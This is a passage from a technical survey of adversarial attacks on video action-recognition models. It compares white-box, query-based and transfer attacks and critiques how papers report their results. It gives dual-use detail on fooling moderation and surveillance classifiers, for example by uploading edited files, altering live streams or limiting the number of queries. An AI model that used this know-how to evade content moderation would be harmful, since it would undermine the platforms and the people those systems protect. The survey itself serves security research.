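In white-box experiments on video, the attacker usually knows the model's parameters, the clip length, the spacing between frames and how the model combines clip scores. The last three don't apply to attacks on a single image.

Experiments that give the attacker less access still make generous assumptions about what the attacker can learn. Jiang and colleagues let the attacker see the top label and its probability, up to a fixed number of queries. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues argue in *Query Efficient Cross-Dataset Transferable Black-Box Attack on Action Recognition* (2022) that remote systems often don't return full scores, and that each query takes more computation for video because the model has more data to process. They also criticise most transfer experiments for training the surrogate on the target's training data, so the attacker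 knows the complete list of labels. Someone trying to get past a moderation system, for example, might know only that it blocks violence.

Attacks on live video also face a time limit. In Plinskiy and colleagues' tests, the average processing time per video ranged from 2.3 to 35.7 seconds, depending on the model, on a powerful data-centre graphics card. Someone editing a file can wait that long, but an attacker altering a live stream at 25 frames a second has 40 milliseconds per frame and can't see what comes next. The first frame of a C3D clip has passed 0.6 seconds before the last one arrives. Li and colleagues therefore compute a universal perturbation in advance, which must work wherever each clip begins.

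### Three attackers

The table compares common experimental assumptions with the situations of three attackers: someone who uploads an edited file to a moderated platform, someone who alters the stream from a camera, and someone who acts in front of a camera.

| Assumption | Edited upload | Altered stream | Acting in front of a camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker can change every pixel value | Yes | Yes | No |
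| The attacker can compute a new perturbation for each video | Yes | Rarely, for lack of time | Only for a scene filmed beforehand |
| The attacker has the model's parameters | Rarely | Possibly | Only if the model is public or leaked |
| The attacker can make thousands of queries | Risky | Only with access to the outputs | Only with access to the outputs |
| The altered pixels reach the model unchanged | Rarely | Depends on the point of access | No |
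| The change has to be hard to see | Not always | If someone is watching | Depends on who is present |

Experiments that optimise a separate perturbation for each video file best match an attacker who uploads videos to a platform. The main differences from these experiments are that the platform will probably re-encode and compress the file, and that thousands of trial uploads could get the account blocked. Transfer attacks avoid the trial uploads, but the attacker still needs a surrogate model that resembles the platform's.

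This attacker may not need to stay within the 8/255 budget. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) discusses attackers who only have to preserve an image's content, for example by changing the background or drawing a line across the picture. Someone spreading banned footage may not mind a visible border or overlay as long as the audience can follow the action. A model that withstands changes of 8/255 could still fail against these visible changes.

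Li and colleagues study an attacker who alters a video stream before classification, either by intercepting it or by installing malware. They assume the attacker knows the model and its training data, which is plausible if the operator uses a public model. They also want the attack to hide only certain actions and leave the rest correctly labelled, because a stream full of strange labels would reveal it. An attacker with this much control could also replay old footage, so a small perturbation is mainly worth the effort if a person is watching or another system would notice the replay.

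An attacker in front of the camera can change only the scene, through lighting, clothing, objects or movement. The result depends on the distance, the angle and the camera, so success on edited video files is weak evidence that such an attack would work. The 2023 survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* found only one physical attack on action recognition, Pony and colleagues' flickering light bulb. A bulb can change the colour of the scene over time, but it can't set each pixel separately. An attacker may not need a computed perturbation; a shoplifter, for example, can keep the hand that takes the goods out of the camera's view.

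## Experiments with full access to the model

The first experiments with computed perturbations on video were white-box attacks on stored clips. In 2018, Wei and colleagues studied how few frames an attacker has to alter. Altering fewer frames should make a video look less suspicious, and it also takes less computation. In their tests, one step of the search took 2.85 seconds when all 40 frames could change and 0.09 seconds when only one could.

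### A penalty that favours few frames

The attack has no fixed perturbation budget. Instead, it searches for the perturbation E that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ‖E‖₂,₁ − ℓ(y, J(X + E))

Here X is the video, y is its true label and J is the model. The loss ℓ is log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the true label, so the loss rises as p falls. The constant λ sets the weight given to the size of the perturbation relative to the loss.

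The L2,1 norm ‖E‖₂,₁ is the sum of the L2 sizes of the changes to each frame. If an attacker changes one frame by 3 and another by 4, the L2 size of the whole perturbation is √(9 + 16) = 5, the same as for a single frame changed by 5. But the L2,1 size is 7 for the two frames and 5 for the single one, so the L2,1 penalty is 40% larger when the change is spread over two frames.

Minimising the L2,1 norm also removes small leftover changes to frames. If one frame changes by 5 and another by 0.1, restoring the second frame lowers the L2,1 size by 0.1 but the L2 size by only 0.001. An optimiser that minimises the L2 size therefore gains little by leaving any frame completely unchanged. Wei and colleagues found that the perturbation shrank towards the end of the video with either norm, but fell to almost zero only with L2,1, as it did over the last 20 frames of the baby-crawling video.

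To control exactly how many frames were altered, they added a mask that allowed changes only at the start of the video. They tested it on 40-frame UCF101 videos.

| Frames the attack could alter | Fooling rate | Mean absolute perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 100% | 0.0698 |
| First 8 | 100% | 0.6145 |
| First 4 | 91.8% | 1.0504 |
| First 1 | 59.7% | 1.9319 |

The average perturbation is 28 times as large in the last row as in the first. It is unclear whether this average covers all 40 frames or only the altered ones, but it is probably only the altered ones. If it covered all 40, the single altered frame would have changed by about 77 per pixel on a 0–255 scale. That would be obvious, and Wei and colleagues describe the altered frames as indistinguishable from the originals.

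The attack does not cap the perturbation, so its 59.7% success rate does not correspond to 8/255 or any other fixed budget. A smaller λ would allow larger changes and might fool the model more often.

### How a change carries forward in time

In the recurrent model that Wei and colleagues attacked, the network's memory carries the effect of a change to the first frame into later frames. The output can therefore be wrong at every later frame, even if the attacker changes only the first.

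Suppose the memory is a single number, and at each frame the network keeps 90% of it and adds the new frame's feature. An attack that raises the first feature by 1 makes the memory too high by 1 at the first frame, 0.9 at the second, 0.81 at the third and about 0.02 at the fortieth. The errors add up to 9.85. The same change to the last frame causes a total error of only 1. If the video's label depends on the average output over all frames, the first frame is nearly ten times as useful to the attacker as the last. (If the label depended only on the final output, the last frame would be about 60 times as useful as the first.)

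In four example videos, Wei and colleagues altered only the first eight frames, but the model also mislabeled the clean frames that followed. In one of the four, it labeled the last four frames correctly again, so the effect can fade.

Wei and colleagues also compared several ways of combining the frames, this time altering the first 20 of 40. The attack fooled an LSTM and a GRU, two recurrent networks with long memories, on 100% of videos, a simpler recurrent network on 95.2%, and a model that just averages the frames' features on 87.3%. They concluded that long memory helps the attack. It probably does, but this comparison is weak evidence. The averaging model has no memory and still failed on most videos, presumably because half the frames it averaged had been altered.

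Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, where they reran the attack. Altering the first of 40 frames fooled their image network with an LSTM on 53% of UCF101 videos, close to the original 59.7%. They then used a search to choose which frame to alter. The search tended to pick early frames for the LSTM model, while its choice varied from video to video for two convolutional models. This is the expected pattern if errors build up in the LSTM's memory.

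### Reaching the pixels through optical flow

In two-stream models, the motion network reads optical flow, but an attacker who edits a video file can change only the frames from which the flow is computed. To use gradients, the attacker has to backpropagate the loss through the flow calculation to the pixels, and traditional flow algorithms are hard to differentiate.

Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, got around this by using FlowNet2, a neural network that estimates flow. Their model takes 11 frames, computes ten flow fields and classifies the result. With a neural network at both stages, the chain rule gives the gradient for each frame. A frame in the middle of the clip, iₙ, contributes to two flow fields, one with the frame before it (Xₙ₋₁) and one with the frame after it (Xₙ), so its gradient has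 two parts:

∂C/∂iₙ = (∂C/∂Xₙ₋₁)(∂Xₙ₋₁/∂iₙ) + (∂C/∂Xₙ)(∂Xₙ/∂iₙ)

C is the classification loss. The first and last frames each contribute to only one flow field, so each has only one of the two terms.

Inkawhich and colleagues used these gradients to build three attacks on the video frames. The simplest applies FGSM to all 11 frames at once. The second ranks the frames by the average size of their gradient and applies the same step to one frame at a time, starting with the highest, until the label changes. The third does the same but recomputes the gradients and the ranking after every unsuccessful step. The table gives the motion network's accuracy on whole UCF101 videos, each classified by averaging the scores of all its 11-frame stacks.

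| Budget (share of the pixel range) | All frames at once | One frame at a time | One at a time, gradients recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.96% | 80.96% | 80.96% |
| 0.005 | 29.44% | 28.88% | 3.91% |
| 0.015 | 28.20% | 25.53% | 0.57% |
| 0.035 | 15.48% | 13.21% | 0.03% |

A budget of 0.005 is little more than one step on the 0–255 scale. At that budget, the third attack altered an average of about three of the 11 frames when it succeeded on a single stack, yet it did far more damage than altering all 11 at once. Recomputing the gradients evidently mattered more than the number of frames altered. Across all the budgets tested, more than 40% of the third attack's successes needed only one altered frame.

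The attacks were untargeted, and some of the wrong labels were similar to the correct ones. In one example, the predicted label changed from Rowing to Breast Stroke or Front Crawl, which also take place in water.

Inkawhich and colleagues attacked only the motion network, arguing that the whole classifier is compromised if this half fails. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a two-stream model also has a network that classifies single frames. In the rowing example, the third attack made Front Crawl the top class, with a score of 49.58%. If the single-frame network had scored Rowing at least 50 points above Front Crawl, the averaged scores would still have ranked Rowing higher. That network would also receive the altered frames, but the attack did not optimise them to fool it.

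The paper also has an early test of attacks by someone who doesn't know the flow algorithm. Inkawhich and colleagues computed perturbations on the FlowNet2 model and fed the altered frames to models that used two traditional algorithms, TV-L1 and Farneback. With all frames altered at a budget of 0.005, accuracy on single stacks fell from 74.01% to 25.74% for the FlowNet2 model, but only from 69.61% to 65.34% with TV-L1 and from 68.94% to 68.26% with Farneback. At a budget of 0.035, accuracy fell to 29.76% with TV-L1 and 28.01% with Farneback.

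At the smallest budget, most of the damage depended on knowing how the model computed flow. The conditions otherwise favored the attacker, since all three classifiers had the same architecture and were trained on the same videos, and FlowNet2 had been fine-tuned to imitate TV-L1. The third attack was also tested on the two traditional models, but the attacker could check after every step whether the target had changed its label, so this test is less informative about an attacker who has no access at all.

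### One altered frame in a convolutional network

In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) found that changing a single frame can fool 3D convolutional networks, even though these networks have no running memory that could carry an error through the video. They took 4,000 videos from Kinetics-400, ten per action, and ran I-FGSM for 30 steps on one frame of a 32-frame clip, trying each position in turn. The table shows the fooling rate at the most vulnerable position. SlowFast combines a network that processes a few widely spaced frames with one that processes all of them, and ir-CSN is a deep 3D network that splits up its filters to reduce computation.

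| Model | Altered frame | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 31st | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| SlowFast | 29th | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| ir-CSN | 1st | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% |

In two of the models, a frame's position strongly affected how easy it was to attack. In I3D, every fourth frame from the third onwards (3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31) was much easier to attack than the rest. In SlowFast, the same was true of every fourth frame from the first (1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29).

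The architecture explains both patterns. The first layer of this version of I3D processes five frames at a time and moves forward two frames between outputs, and the pooling layer after it keeps only every second output. The remaining windows are centred on frames 1, 5, 9 and so on. Within a window, the filter weights have average sizes of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the fifth frame has the most influence. The fifth frames of these windows are frames 3, 7, 11 and so on. Frame 7, for example, is the last frame of one window and the first of the next, with a combined weight of 0.11, while frame 4 has a weight of only 0.01.

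In SlowFast, the vulnerable frames are the eight that both of its networks read. The first layers of ir-CSN treat all frames alike, and its vulnerability was fairly even across frames, with somewhat higher fooling rates near the ends of the clip. Still, at 16/255, altering any single frame fooled ir-CSN on at least 75.4% of videos.

The predicted positions of the vulnerable frames match the observed ones exactly, and even adding random noise to one frame at a time in a hundred videos was enough to reveal the most vulnerable position. Hwang and colleagues didn't retrain a network with a different stride to see whether the vulnerable frames would move, which would have tested the explanation more directly.

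Mu and colleagues also found that the success of the attack on I3D depends on which frame is changed. On UCF101, adding noise to the first frame fooled the model on only 10% of videos. Slightly shifting that frame's pixels too raised the rate to 48%, and also using the search to choose the frame raised it to 99.9%. For the recurrent model, the same two additions raised the rate only from 53% to 57%, presumably because the first frame was already a good choice for that model.

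In *Just One Moment*, the sparse attack of Wei and colleagues fooled I3D on 81% of videos, far above the 10% figure. The two papers used different datasets. Mu and colleagues also allowed only one altered frame and 100 search steps, whereas Hwang and colleagues don't specify how many frames they let the attack alter. Either number could be right for its own set-up, but neither is a good general estimate of how well the attack works on I3D.

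A single altered frame is also hard to see. Hwang and colleagues showed 15 people pairs of three-second videos and asked whether they noticed a difference. People reported differences less often for the attacked videos than for identical pairs, although they easily spotted the larger perturbations when shown the frame as a still. They easily noticed the flickering attack of Pony and colleagues. The test used only four source videos, but viewers have little time to notice a frame that appears for 33 or 40 milliseconds.

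The fooling rates apply to one 32-frame clip, so they probably overstate what one altered frame can do to a model that averages several clips. The researchers also computed universal one-frame perturbations intended for live video, but these needed larger budgets.

### Video transformers

Transformers have since replaced most of these early targets. Researchers have tried some of the same attacks on transformers, and with full access the attacks still work. In *SVASTIN*, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the 2018 sparse attack on MViT, a video transformer. They made the task harder than in the original experiment by choosing a target label and counting a success only if the model gave that label more than 90% confidence. The attack succeeded on all 400 videos from Kinetics-400 and 91 of 101 from UCF101. Against two convolutional models, it succeeded on fewer of the Kinetics-400 videos,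 393 for SlowFast and 348 for TSN, a network that samples frames from across the video.

The old attack needed larger changes to fool the transformer, MViT, than to fool the other two models, but this had more to do with the attack than with the transformer. On Kinetics-400, its root-mean-square change was about 7.5 steps on the 0–255 scale for MViT, compared with 6.1 for SlowFast and 4.6 for TSN. Pan and colleagues also tested their own attack, which trains a small network to blend features of the target action into the video's fine detail. It fooled MViT on all 400 videos with a change of only 2.6 steps, about the same as it needed for the other two models.

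*Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025), a paper on defences, includes undefended models for comparison. AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, lowered the accuracy of a Video Swin transformer on UCF101 from 59.89% to 3.30% at 10/255, and that of a 3D convolutional network from 51.10% to 2.42%. Even without the attack, both models were far less accurate than the best UCF101 models, so they may be easier to fool than models used in practice. But Plinskiy and colleagues (2026) attacked publicly available pretrained models, many of them transformers, and I-FGSM still succeeded on 93% of videos at 8/255.

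These tests confirm the most basic early finding, that small changes can fool a video classifier when the attacker has its gradients. They are less informative about the role of single frames. TimeSformer cuts every frame into patches in the same way, so the explanation for I3D's weak spots does not imply a repeating pattern in TimeSformer. It could still be fragile at every frame position, as ir-CSN was. Running the one-frame attack at each position of a transformer's input would settle this, with little more work than the 2020 experiment required.

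### What an attacker without the parameters is missing

A successful white-box attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but finding one without the model's parameters can be much harder. *ReToMe-VA* (2024) shows this difference in its tests of an attack that Zhipeng Wei and colleagues had designed to transfer between video models. With TimeSformer's own gradients, the attack fooled TimeSformer on 100% of 400 videos. With the gradients of Slow-50, a convolutional network, it fooled Slow-50 on 99% but TimeSformer on only 6.75%. TimeSformer was equally vulnerable in both cases, so the lower rate reflects the difficulty of finding a harmful perturbation without its gradients.

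Some attackers do have the parameters. Anyone can download the models that Hwang and colleagues attacked, so if an operator uses one unchanged, an attacker has nearly the same access as in these experiments. If the operator first fine-tunes the model on their own videos, the attacker knows the original weights but not the final ones. *From Pretrain to Pain* studies this case.

Even an attacker who knows the model's parameters needs the perturbation to reach the model intact. Mu and colleagues found that noise added to a frame may stop working after the frames are compressed into a video file and decompressed. Their own attack, which shifts pixels slightly, survived this better, at least in short videos.

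## Experiments with query access only

An attacker without the model's parameters can estimate the gradient from the scores the model returns, but each estimate takes many queries. Some attacks, such as *FeatureFool* (2025), need no queries, but most other research on this kind of attacker has focused on reducing the number of queries.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

The attacker picks a direction u, which assigns every pixel value an amount to move, takes a small step of size h along it, and measures how much the loss L changes:

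∇ₓL(x) · u ≈ (L(x + hu) − L(x)) / h

This gives the slope of the loss along u. The attacker multiplies the slope by u and averages the results over many random directions. In the earlier three-pixel example, the gradient of the score is (2, −3, 1). The slope along (1, −1, −1) is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, so this direction alone gives the estimate (4, −4, −4), which has the wrong sign for the third pixel. The slopes along (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1) are 0, −2 and 6, and averaging all four estimates gives exactly (2, −3, 1).

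A video has far too many values for the average to become this accurate. With n values and k random directions, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is only about √(k/n), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Jiang and colleagues measured 0.0030 for a search over individual pixel values. The formula gives 0.0032 for this search, which used 48 directions at a time on a 32-frame clip of 224 × 224 pixels (4,816,896 values). A single estimate is nearly useless, but an attack takes hundreds of small steps, and the random errors mostly cancel out.

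An attacker can search fewer numbers by using M fixed patterns and looking only for the best weight for each. The same queries then reveal a larger share of the gradient within those patterns, but the attacker loses everything outside them. If the patterns are random, the gain and the loss cancel out. The method therefore helps only if the patterns contain more of the gradient than random ones would, and much of the research is about how to find such patterns.

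### V-BAD: patterns from image models

Jiang and colleagues took their patterns from image classifiers, whose gradients anyone can compute. Their attack, V-BAD, repeats five steps:

1. Run each frame through image networks trained on ImageNet, and compute a pattern that disrupts the networks' internal features. In a targeted attack, the pattern instead moves the features towards those of a video showing the target action.
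2. Cut the pattern into an 8 × 8 grid of patches per frame, or 2,048 patches for a 32-frame clip.
3. Estimate one weight per patch. The attacker adds the patches to the video with small random weights, queries the model, does the same with the opposite weights, and combines the results of 48 such queries.
4. Multiply each patch by its weight. A negative weight reverses the pattern.
5. Move every pixel value one step in the direction indicated by the weighted pattern, and clip the result to the budget.

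An attacker who wants a specific wrong label, but sees only the top label and its probability, can measure the target label's probability only when that label ranks first. V-BAD therefore starts from a video of the target action and gradually moves it towards the original, keeping the target label on top, until every pixel value is within 0.05 (12.75/255) of the original.

The researchers attacked I3D and an image network with an LSTM, using one video per class from UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400. Targeted attacks succeeded on 93.1% to 100% of videos. Successful targeted attacks averaged from 34,260 queries for I3D on HMDB-51 to 84,294 for the LSTM model on UCF-101. Counting each failure at the limit of 300,000 queries would raise the higher average to about 99,000. Untargeted attacks succeeded on every video, with averages of 197 to 3,642 queries.

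Jiang and colleagues' own baseline suggests that attacks on video never needed about 100 times as many queries as attacks on images. They had expected a gap of that size, so they saw V-BAD's figures as a success. At the time, query-based attacks on images took roughly 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on ImageNet. The baseline, a search over individual pixel values adapted from an image attack, used no image models and took 62,744 to 159,723 queries, 1.5 to 1.9 times as many as V-BAD. It was less reliable than V-BAD, though, and succeeded on only 60% of UCF-101 videos against the LSTM model.

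In a smaller test on 20 UCF-101 classes, V-BAD needed 49,797 queries with patterns from image models and 107,499 with random patterns. Surprisingly, the image-model patterns before weighting pointed very slightly away from the direction the attack needed, with a cosine similarity of −0.0003. This does little harm because the attack can reverse any patch of a pattern by giving it a negative weight. The patterns probably help because image and video networks react to similar fine detail.

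### Choosing frames and regions

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, tried to reduce the number of queries by altering only the frames that matter most. Their attack first moves the original video towards a video of another action, far enough to fool the model. It measures how far the original has to move before the model's label changes, then adjusts the direction to shorten that distance. The attack therefore uses most of its queries to make the change smaller.

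To find the key frames, the attack restores one frame at a time and checks how confident the model remains in the wrong label. If the confidence stays high, the attack can leave that frame unchanged. An optional second stage limits the changes to the salient regions of each frame, which are usually in the foreground.

Restricting the attack to key frames helped little on its own. In untargeted attacks on UCF-101, it reduced the median number of queries from 17,998 to 16,292 for C3D but raised it from 12,360 to 14,714 for a recurrent model. When the attack was also restricted to salient regions, the median was 27% to 32% lower than for the full-video attack in all four combinations of model and dataset. In targeted attacks on C3D, using key frames alone raised the median from 207,945 to 313,229. Choosing the frames took about 40% of the queries in targeted attacks, which was more than the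 smaller search saved.

Ramesh Babu and colleagues trained two agents to make these choices instead. The agents add noise, blur or dead pixels to the chosen patches until the label changes, and the attack then removes any changes that weren't needed. On UCF-101, the dead-pixel version fooled SlowFast on 94% of videos with an average of 419 queries. The researchers list 93% and 1,435 queries for AstFocus, an earlier attack with two agents.

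The 419 queries don't include those used to train the agents, and the paper doesn't report how many that took. An attacker with many videos could spread the training queries over all of them, but for a single video, training might take more queries than the agents save. The comparison with older attacks is also doubtful. Ramesh Babu and colleagues set a limit of 10,000 queries but list an average of 14,160 for the heuristic attack on C3D, so they can't have applied the limit to every attack.

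### Noise that is consistent over time

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Motion-Excited Sampler*, used the video's movement to shape the random noise, giving pixels that move alike the same noise value. Against I3D on UCF-101, with perturbations limited to 0.03 (7.65/255), their attack took an average of 4,748 queries, compared with 8,819 for V-BAD in the same test. Both attacks succeeded on 97% to 98% of videos.

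The researchers then replaced the real movement with invented values in the same moving areas. On 30 UCF-101 classes, the average number of queries rose from 6,876 to at least 11,471, so the pattern of movement seems to matter.

But this attacker also sees more of the model's output than V-BAD's does, because the attack uses the raw scores of the two highest classes, before the model converts them to probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues switched to the standard cross-entropy loss, the attack took an average of 17,362 queries on the same 30 classes, and its success rate fell from 100% to 80%. Some of the advantage over V-BAD may therefore come from the extra information.

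In *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers*, Li, Aich and colleagues (2021) found that the noise doesn't need to follow the video's movement. Their attack, GEO-TRAP, draws one random pattern and makes a version for each frame by shifting and zooming it at random. Trial noise for a C3D clip therefore takes 37,680 numbers (37,632 for the pattern and three per frame for the shift and zoom) instead of 602,112. The attack shifts and zooms only this trial noise, not the video. The final perturbation combines many trials and can be more complicated than any one of them.

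Li and colleagues ran GEO-TRAP and the motion-guided attack on the same four models with a perturbation budget of 10/255. On UCF-101, GEO-TRAP needed an average of 4,887 queries against I3D and 1,547 against SlowFast, while the motion-guided attack needed 7,400 and 4,673. The difference was proportionally smaller for TPN, a network that combines features at several speeds. GEO-TRAP averaged 17,716 queries against it and the motion-guided attack 20,369, and both succeeded on only about 76% of videos. Also allowing rotation and skew tended to increase the number of queries.

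The invented movement values probably scrambled the noise within each frame, whereas GEO-TRAP keeps one recognisable pattern from frame to frame. This could explain why the results of the two experiments appear to conflict. Consistency over time may matter more than following the real motion. Repeating the same noise on every frame worked less well than either method, so some change between frames seems to help too.

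### When the model returns only a label

Finite differences don't work if the model returns only its top label, because a small step almost never changes that label. The attacker can instead start with a video that the model already misclassifies and shrink the perturbation, or submit complete candidate videos until the label changes.

*Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents STDE, an attack that starts with a change that already fools the model and then shrinks it. STDE covers parts of some frames with rectangular patches cut from another video. It keeps 15 candidate arrangements of patches and combines them to create new ones. A new arrangement replaces the worst candidate if it still fools the model and has a better score, which depends mainly on how little of the video the patches cover.

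STDE succeeded on every UCF-101 video against three models. Untargeted attacks took 2,600 to 2,730 queries on average and covered 0.7% to 4.1% of the video. Targeted attacks took 2,700 to 2,850 queries and covered 9.3% to 18.7%. Covered area compares the difficulty of the two goals better than query count does, because most of the queries go into shrinking patches that already work.

In a targeted attack, the patches come from a video of the target action. When they cover nearly a fifth of a C3D clip, the model may be recognising something that is actually in the clip. This is still a problem for a moderation system, but it differs from a mistake caused by invisible changes.

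*Towards Decision-based Sparse Attacks on Video Recognition* (2023), from the same group, presents V-DSA, which alters a small number of scattered pixels instead. V-DSA starts from a perturbation made with an image model and uses optical flow to link the altered pixels across frames so it can search for them together.

*TenAd* (Haghjooei and Rezghi, 2025) reports by far the lowest query count, with an attack that fooled C3D on 98% of UCF-101 videos using an average of 22 queries. The attack builds the perturbation by multiplying four short lists of numbers, for width, height, colour and time, so a C3D clip needs only 112 + 112 + 3 + 16 = 243 numbers.

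However, Haghjooei and Rezghi's attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change the video. Like the key-frame attack, it measures how much the video has to change before the label does. One update takes five of these measurements, and each normally takes several queries, so 22 queries leave little room for a search. The result may mostly show that a strong enough smooth overlay fools C3D. Haghjooei and Rezghi call the changes imperceptible, but they report a structural similarity of 0.42, where 1 means that the frames are identical.

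Gupta and colleagues send the target model complete candidate videos, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. They compute each candidate on a surrogate model by pushing the surrogate's internal features in a random direction. If the target's label doesn't change, they try a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Their surrogate was trained on UCF-101 and their target on Kinetics-400, whereas the transfer experiments they criticise used the same training data for both models.

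With one query, the attack fooled the target on 17% of the videos that the target had first classified correctly. This rose to 29% with up to ten queries, 33% with up to 100 and 35% with up to 1,000, so most of the benefit came from the first ten queries. Random perturbations reached only 5% with 1,000 queries. With up to 100 queries, a simpler version of the attack that chose its directions at random reached 31% on this target but only 9% to 14% on two video transformers. These rates are much lower than STDE's 100%, but the attack uses small perturbations and needs far fewer queries.

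### Restyled videos, logos and comments

Some attackers don't need to hide their changes as long as the video looks like something a person might have made. In *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2021) add text that scrolls across the picture, like viewers' comments on some Asian video sites. An agent learns where to put the comments and how transparent to make them. When Jiang and colleagues re-ran this attack for comparison with STDE, it fooled C3D on 71% of UCF-101 videos, with 4,222 queries on average and about 7% of the video covered. With only the top label available, it succeeded on 59%.

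StyleFool, by Cao and colleagues (2022), applies the style of an image to the whole video. It picks an image with similar colours so that the result doesn't look too strange, then uses queries to search for a further perturbation. In untargeted attacks, about half of the restyled videos fooled the classifier before this search began. An average query count would be misleading here, because the remaining videos may need a long search.

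LogoStyleFool (2023) restricts the change to a restyled logo placed on the video. An agent first chooses the logo, its style and its position, and the attack then optimises the pixels inside the logo. Most of the picture stays unchanged, and viewers are used to seeing a logo in the corner.

For all three attacks, a query count doesn't show whether viewers would find the altered video normal.

### Which query counts can be compared

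The table shows one or two typical results for each attack. Queries are averages unless marked otherwise.

| Attack | Run by | Model, dataset | Goal | Budget | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-BAD | Jiang and colleagues | I3D, UCF-101 | Untargeted | 12.75/255 | 100% | 3,642 |
| V-BAD | Jiang and colleagues | I3D, UCF-101 | Targeted | 12.75/255 | 98% | 60,687 (successes only) |
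| V-BAD | Zhang and colleagues | I3D, UCF-101 | Untargeted | 7.65/255 | 97% | 8,819 |
| Motion-guided | Zhang and colleagues | I3D, UCF-101 | Untargeted | 7.65/255 | 98% | 4,748 |
| Motion-guided | Li and colleagues | I3D, UCF-101 | Untargeted | 10/255 | 94% | 7,400 |
| GEO-TRAP | Li and colleagues | I3D, UCF-101 | Untargeted | 10/255 | 97% | 4,887 |
| Motion-guided | Li and colleagues | I3D, UCF-101 | Targeted | 10/255 | 60% | 96,498 |
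| GEO-TRAP | Li and colleagues | I3D, UCF-101 | Targeted | 10/255 | 75% | 76,708 |
| Key frames and regions | Wei and colleagues | C3D, UCF-101 | Untargeted | None | 100% | 12,940 (median) |
| Two agents, noise | Ramesh Babu and colleagues | C3D, UCF-101 | Untargeted | None | 96% | 2,829 (without training) |
| STDE, label only | Jiang and colleagues | C3D, UCF-101 | Untargeted | None; patches cover 4.1% | 100% | 2,600 |
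| TenAd, label only | Haghjooei and Rezghi | C3D, UCF-101 | Untargeted | None | 98% | 22 |
| Orthogonal directions, label only | Gupta and colleagues | R(2+1)D, Kinetics-400 | Untargeted | 4/255 | 29% | At most 10 |

Only three pairs of rows are directly comparable, because the same researchers ran both attacks on the same model with the same goal and budget. Zhang and colleagues compared V-BAD with the motion-guided attack, and Li and colleagues compared the motion-guided attack with GEO-TRAP in one untargeted and one targeted test. In each pair, the newer attack needed fewer queries and succeeded at least as often.

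Comparisons across papers are much less reliable. Four papers report untargeted results for the heuristic key-frame attack against C3D on UCF-101:

| Run by | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 100% | 12,940 (median) |
| Li and colleagues | 70% | 5,206 |
| Ramesh Babu and colleagues | 30% | 14,160 |
| Haghjooei and Rezghi | 97.5% | 53,596 |

The highest count is ten times the lowest. V-BAD's count varies even more on the same model and dataset, from 4,890 queries in Ramesh Babu and colleagues' comparison to 71,481 in Haghjooei and Rezghi's. The papers may have used different stopping rules, query limits or versions of C3D. A new attack that seems to need a fifth as many queries as an older one in another paper may therefore be no better.

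Average query counts also depend on how failed attacks are counted, so a single average can't show how many queries an attacker should expect to need. Against C3D, GEO-TRAP averaged 11,490 queries and failed on 13.8% of videos. If each failure used the full 60,000 queries, failures contributed about 8,280 to that average, and successful attacks averaged only about 3,700 queries.

### Whether a real service would allow it

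The researchers ran all the attacks in the table against models they had trained or downloaded, so nobody could block their accounts or charge them for queries. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran did test Google's service in 2017 but didn't use its outputs to search for a small perturbation.

V-BAD needed 84,294 queries for a single video in the test that required the most, which would take over 23 hours at one query per second. If uploading and processing took ten seconds per query, the attack would take almost ten days. A company that sells video labelling might accept that many queries from a paying customer, but a moderated platform might well block the account. Gupta and colleagues argue that an attack with unlimited queries isn't a practical threat, and ten uploads would be easier to hide.

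Numerical precision may be a bigger obstacle than the number of queries. In Jiang and colleagues' description, the targeted version of V-BAD changes pixel values by no more than a few millionths of their range when it estimates the patch weights. An 8-bit video file stores pixel values in steps of about four thousandths of that range, so saving the trial clips would erase the differences between them. A service that rounds its probabilities to two decimal places would also hide the effect of such small changes.

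An attacker could take larger steps, but the estimates would become less accurate and the attack might need more queries. STDE needs only the label, and its patches are large enough to survive rounding. It would still have to work after compression and on a service that may not process every frame. A useful next experiment would send each query as a compressed file to a model behind an ordinary web interface, with rounded scores and a daily query limit, and measure how many attacks still succeed.

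## Experiments with attacks transferred from other models

A perturbation computed on one model, the surrogate, can fool another because networks trained on similar images respond to similar edges and textures, so some of the pixel changes that raise one network's loss also raise the other's.

An attack can transfer even if the two networks agree only slightly on which changes raise the loss. Suppose an attacker moves every value of a C3D clip by ε in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss, and this also raises the target's loss for 51% of the values. If all values matter equally, the other 49% cancel most of that effect, leaving a net push from 2% of the 602,112 values, or about 12,000. Random changes of the same size leave a net push from about 776. The transferred perturbation is therefore about 15 times as effective as noise, but only 2% as effective as an attack that uses the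 target's own gradients.

### Different models rely on different frames

Early attacks on video transferred poorly between models. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, suggested that this is because models base their decisions on different moments in a clip. They estimated how much each frame matters to a model, for example by blanking the frame and measuring how much the loss rises. They then compared the models' frame rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations among six models were low across 400 Kinetics-400 clips.

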